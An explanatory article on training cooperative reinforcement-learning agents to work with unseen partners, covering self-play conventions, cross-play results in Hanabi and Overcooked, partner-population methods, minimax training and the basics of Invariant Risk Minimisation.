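# Training with varied partners so that an agent works with strangers: what Invariant Risk Minimisation suggests and where the transfer stops

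## Why agents fail with partners they have not met

Partner generalisation, in multi-agent machine learning, is the ability of a trained agent to work with other agents that were absent from its training. Agents trained together by standard methods often become excellent with each other but poor with anyone else, human or artificial. The obvious remedy is to train with many different partners instead of one, but researchers disagree about how much this helps and what an agent should learn from the variety. One suggestion comes from Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), a method devised for prediction, which looks for relationships that hold across all of its data sources.

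The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state of the game and picks an action. The game then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses π(a|s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones discounted, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return.

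A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to more than one player. Littman (1994) proposed it in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* to replace the single-agent model, which does not allow for a second agent that learns. With two players, the transition function T(s′|s,a,b) gives the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s, the agent's action a and the partner's action b. If the game is fully cooperative, both players receive the same reward R(s,a,b).

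### Self-play and conventions

The usual way to train for such a game is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. It works very well for chess, Go and poker. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that all optimal policies are interchangeable in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It therefore doesn't matter which optimal policy training finds in those games, but it can matter a great deal in cooperative ones.

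In a simple coordination game, two agents must each choose one of two meeting points, A or B, without communicating. They score 1 if they choose the same point and 0 otherwise, and nothing distinguishes A from B. When an agent trains in self-play, with a copy of itself, random variation early in training tips the pair towards one point, and each copy then scores more by choosing the point the other favours. The pair settles on "always A" or "always B" and scores 1 every time. Each training run is equally likely to settle on either point, so when agents from separate runs are paired, half of the pairs always score 1 and the other half always score 0, for an average of 0.5.

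"Always A" is a convention, an arbitrary but workable way of coordinating. Testing agents with partners from separate training runs is called cross-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard calculation. Researchers train several pairs by one method, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run), and enter the score of every possible pairing in a square table. The mean of the diagonal, where agents meet their own training partners, is the self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the cross-play score. The self-play score minus the cross-play score is the usual measure of how much the agents depend on private conventions. In the meeting-point game, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

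Treutlein and colleagues give a version with robots on a collision course. Each training run settles on swerving left or right, and robots from different runs crash half the time. Larger games offer many more chances to disagree. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players cannot see their own cards and must rely on a limited supply of hints. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents by one self-play method, varying the seed and the shape of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners (self-play) and 2.52 with each other (cross-play), so a high self-play score is very poor evidence of how an agent will do with strangers. One agent used a hint about a particular colour to signal discarding the first card, but its new partner took it to mean playing the second.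 When Hu and colleagues also trained the agents to predict which cards were playable, the self-play average barely changed (24.09), but the cross-play average rose to 17.65.

The same weakness does not ruin self-play agents when they face human opponents at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is because competition is more forgiving, and illustrates the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, it counts on its partner to help it reach 8, but the partner errs and the agent gets 1, the worst outcome available. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) adds that competitive self-play keeps generating new experience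 because each side gains by exploiting the other, whereas once a cooperative pair has found a solution that works, neither member gains by trying another.

Agents do not always perform worse with partners they have not met. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five independent training runs had cross-play success and realism within the variation seen in self-play.

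### A partner as an environment

Suppose that the partner's policy does not change, and write q(b|s) for the probability that the partner takes action b in state s. The agent has no control over b. From its side, the partner's choice is one more source of chance in how the game responds, and it can average that choice out:

P_q(s′|s,a) = Σ_b q(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b)

r_q(s,a) = Σ_b q(b|s) R(s,a,b)

With the partner treated as part of the environment, the problem is an ordinary single-agent task with transitions P_q and rewards r_q, and the policy that earns the most reward in it is the best response to q. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent this way, with an imitation of a human player built into the game's dynamics. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) applies the same step to larger groups by averaging over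 the fixed players, which turns an N-player game into a smaller game for the players under test.

The meeting-point game has only one state, so a change of partner can change only the reward. A partner who always goes to A makes A worth 1 and B worth 0. A partner who always goes to B swaps the two values, and one who tosses a coin makes both worth 0.5. The agent therefore faces a different problem with each partner, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

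Each partner therefore generates data with its own distribution, which the IRM literature calls an environment. An agent that meets a new partner faces a distribution shift, because it learned from one distribution and must act in another. Wibowo and colleagues define such a shift as a change in at least one of the functions that generate the interaction, and they distinguish changes between training and deployment from changes during play. Replacing one frozen partner with another is the first kind. Wibowo and colleagues also warn that an agent robust to one kind of change may not be robust to others, so it matters exactly what a new partner changes.

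The reduction needs a partner who is not learning and who responds only to the current state. The first condition is why Littman allowed other agents into the single-agent model only if their behaviour was fixed. If the partner remembers earlier moves, the state has to include that history, and the agent may not be able to observe all of it. *RILI* (2022) models a harder case, in which transitions and rewards depend on the partner's hidden strategy. This strategy is constant within one interaction but can change before the next in response to what the agent did, so no single q describes the partner. The reduction is exact for frozen programs and at best an approximation for people, who adjust to whomever they are playing with.

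### Overcooked

Alongside Hanabi, one of the most popular tests of cooperation with strangers is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, and they try to serve as many as possible before time runs out. A cook can move in four directions, wait, or "interact", which has a different effect depending on the object in front of the cook. Both players can see the whole kitchen.

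There are five standard layouts. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook stands closer to some of the equipment, so the cooks do better if they divide the work sensibly. Coordination Ring makes both cooks travel around a loop, where they can block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter works better than carrying them round it. Raw scores from different papers are often not comparable because later versions change details. For example, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses tomatoes and counts deliveries instead of points.

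### Unfamiliar states and clashing conventions

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways a new partner can cause an agent to fail. The partner may lead the agent into states it never saw in training, or the partner's behaviour may change which action is best in familiar states.

The Button Game isolates one cause of failure, which is unfamiliar states. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can win every time by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the pair needs no convention. Self-play pairs still fail in cross-play, because each Bob has learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit during training. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored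 perfectly with every partner.

The meeting-point game, by contrast, has only one state. The agent has seen it thousands of times, and more experience of it with the same partner doesn't help. In terms of the reduction, suppose the partner changes from q to q′. The best action in the meeting-point game under q is the worst under q′, whereas in the Button Game one policy is optimal under both, and the agent just never learned the part of it that q′ requires.

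To find out which problem Overcooked poses, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play. They trained ten more whose episodes began from states collected by pairing the agents in that group with one another. The second ten still practised only with themselves, so they could not form conventions with one another, but they had seen the kinds of situations that arise with a stranger.

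| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Overcooked comes mostly from poor coverage of states. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly vanishes with varied starts. In Coordination Ring, 71 points remain, partly as an artefact of self-play also rising, to 269. Gessler and colleagues also suspect that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, which is what makes the meeting-point game hard. Even so, varied starts more than doubled cross-play scores in both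 Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit without any practice with strangers.

*OvercookedV2* redesigns Overcooked so that only one cook can see the recipe and has to signal it to the other. In the simplest of its signalling kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 with the partners they had trained with and −55 with partners from other training runs (cross-play). Training from varied starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17. Good results in the original Overcooked are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle clashing conventions.

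*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason agents fail with new partners in games where effort reduces an agent's own reward. One agent of a pair can learn to leave the work to the other. This works well with a hard-working partner but badly with one that has learned the same habit.

### Which strangers?

Cramped Room shows why it matters who the stranger is. Its cross-play gap is only 2 points, but Gessler and colleagues found that publicly available agents for this kitchen, trained by several methods, could break down when a person did something ordinary, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

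Two research traditions define a stranger differently. In zero-shot coordination, in the strict sense of Hu and colleagues, designers agree on a learning method, train their agents separately and then bring them together with no further training. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must be able to join teammates of any origin. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions of ad hoc teamwork: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and a common objective, although teammates may have compatible goals of their own.

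Treutlein and colleagues use a game of ten levers to show how much an agent's best choice can depend on whether its partners were trained by self-play or designed to work with strangers. Two players score only if they pull the same lever. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Partners trained by self-play will each have settled on one of the nine, so an agent preparing for them should also choose one of the nine. It will match about one time in nine, whereas it would never match on the tenth. If both designers are preparing for strangers, both can see that only the tenth lever stands out, and their agents can score 0.9 every time.

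Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, Strouse and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, and Jha and colleagues reserve "ad hoc teamplay" for partners trained by a different algorithm. How the test partners were produced is therefore a safer guide than the name. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) separates cross-play within one training method from cross-play between methods, and notes that success within a method does not indicate success with agents trained by other methods.

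Wolski and colleagues tested a case between those two. They varied the code-level details of Other-Play, a form of self-play that Hu and colleagues designed for playing with strangers, and kept the 11 of 22 versions that played competently with themselves. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that small differences in code do little harm, at least for this method in this game. The result can't be extended to partners that learned in some other way, or to people. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies the same question in language models, which have to cooperate through ordinary language with no protocol agreed in advance.

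### Four views of how to prepare

Strouse and colleagues argue that diversity matters most, and train an agent with a population of partners, which are frozen policies that differ in conventions and skill. Under an approach modelled on IRM, the agent would compare its training partners and rely on whatever holds with all of them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a third approach, in which the agent works out during play what type of partner it has and responds to that type. Others use no partner population. Jha and colleagues vary the kitchen while the agent plays only with itself, and Qu and colleagues change the training objective so that the agent guards against departures from its partner's expected play.

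## The case for covering as many kinds of partner as possible

Supporters of the coverage view want an agent to train with so many kinds of partner that any stranger will resemble one it has already trained with. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that coordinates well with an infinite set of different partners can also coordinate with people. They argue that a finite set is more likely to include most of what people do if its partners are more varied.

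Write J(π, π_k) for the expected return of an agent with policy π when it plays with partner π_k. Given K frozen partners, training looks for the policy that maximises the average return:

(1/K) Σ_k J(π, π_k)

Training with varied partners is a form of pooled training, which optimises average performance over all sources of data. The resulting policy is the best response to the population of partners as a whole.

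Nobody tells the agent which partner it has drawn, so the value of variety depends partly on whether the agent can remember. Suppose half of the partners in the meeting-point game always go to A and half always go to B. In a single round, every policy averages 0.5 and a varied population doesn't help. If the same pair plays ten rounds, an agent with memory can guess in the first round and then go wherever its partner went, averaging 9.5 out of 10. Pooled training rewards this adjustment without any separate mechanism for it.

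### Fictitious Co-Play

The simplest way to build a population of partners is to rely on chance. In Fictitious Co-Play, Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 Overcooked agents in self-play, changing only the random seed. They kept three versions, or checkpoints, of each agent: the untrained network, a version that earned about half of the final reward, and the finished agent. The different seeds were meant to produce different conventions, and the earlier checkpoints were meant to provide different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96. The partners were frozen, so only the new agent could adapt.

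The checkpoints mattered a great deal. When paired with a program that imitated human players, agents trained on the full population delivered 10.6 soups per episode, while agents trained only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With untrained partners, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Varying the partners' network architecture as well as their skill did not improve results further. The benefit of the checkpoints fits the finding of Gessler and colleagues that agents fail in Overcooked mostly because of unfamiliar states, since a clumsy partner probably leads the agent into more of them than a skilled one does.

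Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute episodes with agents trained by different methods. People delivered the most soups when paired with a Fictitious Co-Play agent. The t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) was 12.3 against self-play agents, 8.2 against agents from a population that had trained together, and 7.8 against agents trained with an imitation of a human; values above about 2 usually count as statistically significant. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, but the preference over the imitation-trained agent was marginal (t = 2.0, p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

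### How many random partners are enough?

Suppose a certain kind of partner makes up a share p of the partners a training procedure produces. The probability that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If the share is 5%, the probability is 0.66 for 8 runs, 0.36 for 20 and 0.05 for 60. When sampling conventions, the 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play are closer to 32 independent draws than to 96, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The probability that 32 draws all miss a convention with a 5% share is 0.19.

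Covering every kind takes more runs than covering one. With twenty equally common kinds, 60 runs still miss about one on average. The calculation also assumes that the procedure can produce the stranger's kind. If self-play never leads to some habit that is common among people, p is zero and extra seeds don't help. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games may need an unrealistically large population, and suggest generating variety automatically.

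### Rewarding partners for being different

Trajectory Diversity, proposed by Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trains the partners and their common best response (BR) together. It maximises

Σ_i [J(BR, π_i) + J(π_i, π_i)] + J(BR, BR) + α · JSD(π_1, …, π_n)

The first terms reward good play between the best response and each partner, and between each policy and a copy of itself. The last term, weighted by α, is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures roughly how easily an observer could tell which partner had played a game from a record of that game.

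Lupu and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a ten-by-ten table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and ten of the cells pay 1. Eight of those cells each have a row and a column to themselves, but the other two share the first column. The two partners in a population must differ, and one best response must score 1 with both. Only the first column allows this, because it pays 1 with either of two rows. Lupu and colleagues trained 50 such populations separately, and their best responses coordinated perfectly with each other. Without the diversity term, best responses did only slightly better than chance in cross-play, and no better than agents trained alone. Variety here steers separate training runs towards the same robust choice, which zero-shot coordination in the strict sense requires.

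The full paper of the same name, by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), applies the method to Hanabi with agents that already used Other-Play. Agents trained individually averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Best responses to an ordinary pool of partners were barely better, at 23.66, while best responses to a pool trained with the diversity term averaged 24.09.

Maximum Entropy Population training, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a simpler measure. It averages the partners' action probabilities in each state to get a mean policy, π̄(a|s), and rewards the population for the entropy (the unpredictability) of that policy. Each partner earns R − α log π̄(a|s), so an action brings a larger bonus if the population rarely takes it. The measure's weakness is that it can give random play the same score as distinct conventions. Two partners who always go left and two who always go right have the same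 mean policy as four who toss a coin at every step.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how often the agent meets each partner. Under equal sampling, an agent can raise its average score by exploiting easy partners and neglecting hard ones. They therefore ranked the partners from easiest to hardest and sampled each in proportion to its rank cubed. Their population had five agents with three checkpoints each, so the hardest of the 15 partners appeared in about 23% of episodes instead of 7%. In all five standard kitchens, the resulting agents scored higher with an imitation of a human player than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with partners from ten self-play runs, though the original Fictitious Co-Play used 32 runs.

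Partners can look different without playing differently in any way that matters. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work identically but walk by different routes. A statistical measure counts them as diverse, yet members of the two pairs could swap places with no loss. Their method, CoMeDi, instead looks for conventions that are incompatible. It trains them one at a time, and each new convention π_n maximises

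J(π_n, π_n) − α J(π_n, π\*) + β J_M(π_n, π\*)

Here π\* is the earlier convention that works best with the new one. The first term rewards success in self-play, and the second penalises success with π\*.

On their own, these two terms encourage sabotage. A cook can put a plate in an odd place at the start and watch whether its partner picks it up. If the partner doesn't, the cook knows it isn't playing with its own copy and stops working. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake. It produces a low score with other conventions even when the strategies are nearly the same. The third term, J_M, is the return from "mixed-play", in which an episode begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play and then switches to self-play without warning. The cook can then no longer tell from a failed handshake that its partner is a stranger, and sabotage lowers J_M. In a small balancing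 game, players trained without mixed-play stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games. Players trained with mixed-play and a suitable β never did, and their self-play score was perfect.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent to imitate all the conventions while also maximising its own self-play score. They tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. The CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68, against 2.48 without mixed-play, 2.24 with a statistical diversity measure and 2.08 for plain self-play. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Of the 25 people, 20 most often followed the convention that plain self-play had found, but none followed a single convention throughout. The self-play agent's low score suggests that it couldn't cope when people departed from that convention.

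### What coverage guarantees

Suppose that a stranger picks one of the training partners at the start of an episode, choosing partner k with probability w_k, and behaves exactly like that partner until the end. The agent's expected return is then a weighted average of its returns with the training partners, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member:

J(π, stranger) = Σ_k w_k J(π, π_k) ≥ min_k J(π, π_k)

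If the agent earns 10, 8 and 2 with three partners, and a stranger copies those partners with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent's expected return with the stranger is 7.8. The expected return is at least 2 whatever the probabilities are. The agent doesn't need to know the probabilities or recognise which partner the stranger is copying.

The floor is the agent's return with the partner it does worst with. Pooled training maximises the average return across partners instead, so returns of 10, 8 and 2, which average 6.7, count as better than returns of 6, 6 and 6, despite the lower floor.

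The guarantee fails if the stranger changes partway through an episode. Suppose the meeting-point game has two rounds, only the second counts, and the agent trains with one partner who always chooses A and another who always chooses B. An agent that repeats its partner's first choice scores 1 with both, so its floor is 1. A stranger who tosses a coin in each round takes the two partners' actions in equal proportions, but the agent averages only 0.5 with them. If the stranger always switches after the first round, the agent scores 0, even though each move is one that a training partner makes. The agent's return is a weighted average over plans for a whole episode, not over single moves. This matters for people, since no user in the CoMeDi study kept to one convention.

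A stranger might also be close to a training partner without being identical. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound for the case where, for every action in every state, the ratio between the stranger's probability and the training partner's is within ε of 1. The agent's return with the stranger is then above C(1 − ε)^T, where C is its worst-case return in training and T is the number of steps in the episode. This bound weakens very quickly as ε grows. In an Overcooked episode of 400 steps, it is 67% of C when ε is 0.1%, but less than 2% of C when ε is 1%. Agents may do far better in practice, but the theorem gives little assurance about how they will do with people.

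### Training for the worst mix of partners

If the floor is what matters, training can try to raise it directly. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, replace equal shares with the mix of partners that is worst for the agent:

max_π min_β Σ_k β_k J(π, π_k)

Here β_k is partner k's share of the mix. Training alternates between shifting the shares towards partners with whom the agent is doing badly and improving the agent on the current mix. For any fixed agent, the worst possible mix consists entirely of its hardest partner, so solving the problem maximises worst-case return. Once the agent improves with that partner, another may become the hardest, so the shares keep moving during training.

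This scheme fails if nobody can score with a certain partner, because that partner will dominate the training mix and the agent will learn nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore also test a version based on regret, which is the best return anyone could get with a partner minus the return the agent gets. Regret is zero for a partner nobody can score with, so that partner drops out of the mix. However, computing regret requires a separate best response for each partner.

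They tried both versions in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The agents trained with nine fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and then met 512 strategies close to those nine. Training for the worst mix gave a worst-case return of 3.00 on both sets, while equal shares gave 2.00 on the training set and 2.48 on the new one. An agent earns that 3.00 by defecting against a constant defector. But the agent trained for the worst mix had played so much against defection that it hadn't learned to respond to cooperation, and against one of the nine training strategies it fell 9.00 short of the best possible return. The largest shortfall was 4.97 with equal shares and 3.79 with the regret version.

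Villin and colleagues also trained agents for two Overcooked-style kitchens. The ten training partners differed in how much they valued other players' rewards and how strongly they avoided penalties. One set of unseen partners came from the procedure that generated the training partners, run with a different seed, and another came from Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues' test suite.

| Training mix | Seen, average | Seen, worst | Unseen, average | Unseen, worst | Melting Pot, average | Melting Pot, worst |
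|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mix, by return | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 | 274 | 225 |
| Worst mix, by regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 | 207 | 149 |
| Equal shares | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 | 172 | 106 |
| Self-play | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 | 101 | 29 |

Training for the worst mix did best on every measure in the table, even average return with the training partners, which training with equal shares is supposed to maximise. The equal-shares agents had evidently not reached their best policy, so some of the advantage probably came from faster learning rather than a better objective. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix worked like a curriculum.

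Choosing the mix well did not remove the need for coverage. The worst-case return fell from 225 with seen partners to 66 with unseen ones, although both groups came from the same procedure. The theoretical guarantee for nearby strangers is also weak. It allows a loss of up to εT²r/2, where r is the largest reward in one step and ε now measures the total difference in action probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, with ε = 0.5, that is 11.25 points, much more than the floor of 3.00. The theorem therefore did not guarantee that returns would stay at or above the floor, although they did in the experiment.

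### Cost and guesswork

Critics object that populations take a lot of computation to train and that designers build them by rules of thumb. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, which took three to eight days, and they needed 32 partners before the main run could start. Designers must also choose how to measure diversity and how heavily to reward it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used an entropy weight of 0.01 in most kitchens but 0.04 in Forced Coordination.

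There is good evidence that these choices are unreliable. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built an Overcooked population that was more behaviourally diverse than the others they compared, but it led to worse coordination with new partners. After trying several measures of diversity, they concluded that a population's diversity is not a good indicator of how well its trainee will do. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022), replacing one diversity measure with another barely changed the scores. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, compared methods in four layouts where players see only part of the map. Fictitious Co-Play beat Maximum Entropy Population training by 142 to 116 in one layout and the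 two were within five points in the other three, so the advantage that Zhao and colleagues reported is not general.

Yang and colleagues add that any finite set of policies represents only some of the possible partners. Some researchers respond by training a generative model on recorded games and sampling new partners from it, though the model still depends on which games they recorded.

The objection that many partners take too much training is easier to answer. Training produces checkpoints anyway, and a frozen population can be reused for many later agents. The method also avoids collecting human data, which is expensive. Partners no longer need a training run each. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them as short programs.

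Supporters of coverage can also give a principled reason for at least one of the rules. Sarkar and colleagues imagine matching each stranger with whichever convention in a set suits it best, and ask how much a new convention π_n would raise the average return. The gain is at least

p(π_n) · [J(π_n, π_n) − max J(π_n, π\*)]

where the maximum is over the conventions already in the set and p(π_n) is the probability that a stranger plays the new one. The bracket is large when a convention works well with itself and badly with all the others, which is what CoMeDi looks for. A designer can measure the bracket in simulation, but p(π_n) depends on who the strangers will be, and CoMeDi leaves it out of the objective. Handshakes are a case where the bracket is large and p(π_n) is close to zero. Mixed-play discourages that particular kind of implausible partner, but estimating how common the remaining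 conventions are requires some knowledge of the people or programs the agent will meet.

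## What Invariant Risk Minimisation claims

The guarantee for a varied population covers strangers who behave exactly like one of the training partners. Invariant Risk Minimisation is meant to work on data that differ from every training source and from every mixture of those sources. It comes from supervised learning, where a program learns to predict an answer from fixed data and nothing reacts to its predictions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes it as a way to find the relationships in training data that will still hold elsewhere.

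### Correlations that break

"Invariant Risk Minimisation" opens with the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network can get nearly every training photo right by labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it mislabels a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, because its link to the right answer changes from one place to another.

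Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, and 90% in another. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass isn't fixed. Researchers usually shuffle all their examples together before training, which discards this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources apart and treat each one as an environment. The sources have to differ, because two random halves of one data set have the same distribution and comparing them can't show which links vary.

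Here X is the input, Y is the answer, and R_e(f) is the risk of predictor f in environment e, meaning its average loss there. Pooled training minimises the sum of R_e(f) over the training environments. The goal of IRM is to keep the largest R_e(f) low over all environments, including those that supplied no training data. This would be hopeless if unseen environments could differ from the training ones in any way, so the theory assumes that all environments share some stable relationship between Y and part of X.

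### An example with two inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equations, in which each noise term is random with mean zero:

X1 = noise with variance s

Y = X1 + noise with variance s

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

X1 causes Y, which in turn causes X2. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 in environments with different values of s. The best linear rule that uses both inputs gives X1 a weight of 1/(s + 1) and X2 a weight of s/(s + 1), so its weights depend on the environment. The best rule that uses X1 alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment.

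Suppose the two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. Pooled training with equal amounts of data from each gives weights of about 0.06 on X1 and 0.94 on X2. The table compares the mean squared error of this rule with that of the X1 rule in both training environments and in a third, where s = 0.1.

| s | Best weight on X1 | Best weight on X2 | Best prediction if X1 = 2 and X2 = 4 | Error of pooled rule | Error of X1 rule |
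|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (training) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 3.82 | 0.92 | 10 |
| 20 (training) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.90 | 0.96 | 20 |
| 0.1 (new) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.18 | 0.88 | 0.1 |

For the inputs in the table, the pooled rule predicts 3.88 in every environment and the X1 rule predicts 2. The pooled rule does very well in training because X2 tracks Y closely when s is large. In the new environment, X1 tracks Y more closely than X2 does, and the pooled rule's error is almost nine times that of the X1 rule.

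If only s could change, this would be a weak argument for the X1 rule. The pooled rule has the lower error whenever s is above about 0.88, and at s = 1,000 its error is 4.8, compared with 1,000 for the X1 rule. The argument depends on a wider set of environments, in which something can also change X1 or X2 directly while the noise in Y stays within a fixed limit. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of setting X2 to a million. The pooled rule then predicts roughly 940,000, while the X1 rule is unaffected. Across all such environments, the X1 rule is the only linear rule whose worst-case error is finite.

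### Invariant predictors

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final rule w, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor is w∘Φ ("w after Φ"). Φ gives an invariant predictor if the same w is optimal on those features in every environment. In the two-input example, Φ keeps X1 and discards X2, and w multiplies by 1. For the photographs, Φ would ideally extract the animal's shape and ignore the background.

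For the usual loss functions, this definition means that examples with the same features have the same average answer in every environment, though some features may be more common in one environment than in another. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates the condition for classification as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), where Y is the answer, E is the environment the example came from, and Φ(X) is its features. Once you know the features, knowing the environment doesn't help you predict the answer.

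The idea grew out of a method for finding causes, introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). The method relies on the fact that the distribution of Y given all of its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables but not on Y itself. It tests whether a regression on each subset of the input variables behaves the same way in every environment, then keeps the variables that all the passing subsets share. The researcher doesn't need to know what interventions produced the environments, and the method limits the probability of naming a false cause.

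Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would work on images. Choosing a subset of the raw inputs is unsuited to them because the number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, and no fixed set of pixels identifies a cow, which can be anywhere in the picture. IRM therefore learns its features. It also has a weaker requirement, that the best rule be the same in every environment. The earlier method requires prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, so it would reject even X1 in the two-input example, where the error variance rises from 10 to 20.

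Invariance isn't enough on its own. A predictor that ignores its input and always outputs zero is invariant in the two-input example, but it is useless. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total error:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final rule w′ makes R_e(w′∘Φ) lower

Finding Φ and w is a two-level optimisation problem, because checking any candidate requires an inner optimisation in each environment to find the best final rule for that Φ. This takes a lot of computation when Φ is a neural network.

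### The practical version, IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty based on the slope of the error with respect to w in each environment. This slope is zero when w is optimal. A penalty based on the distance between w and the best final rule in each environment would be more obvious, but it is hard to minimise by gradual training. As Φ's weight on X2 shrinks towards zero, the best final rule compensates by multiplying X2 by an ever larger number. The distance drops abruptly only when the weight is exactly zero, so gradual training can't reach that point.

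Another loophole remains. Halving every feature and doubling w leaves the predictions the same but makes the penalty smaller. They close it by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ becomes the entire predictor. The result is IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The first term is the ordinary error, as in pooled training. The slope in the second term measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if someone multiplied every prediction by a number slightly different from 1. If the slope is zero, no such rescaling would help in that environment. The weight λ sets how heavily violations of invariance are penalised, and λ = 0 gives pooled training.

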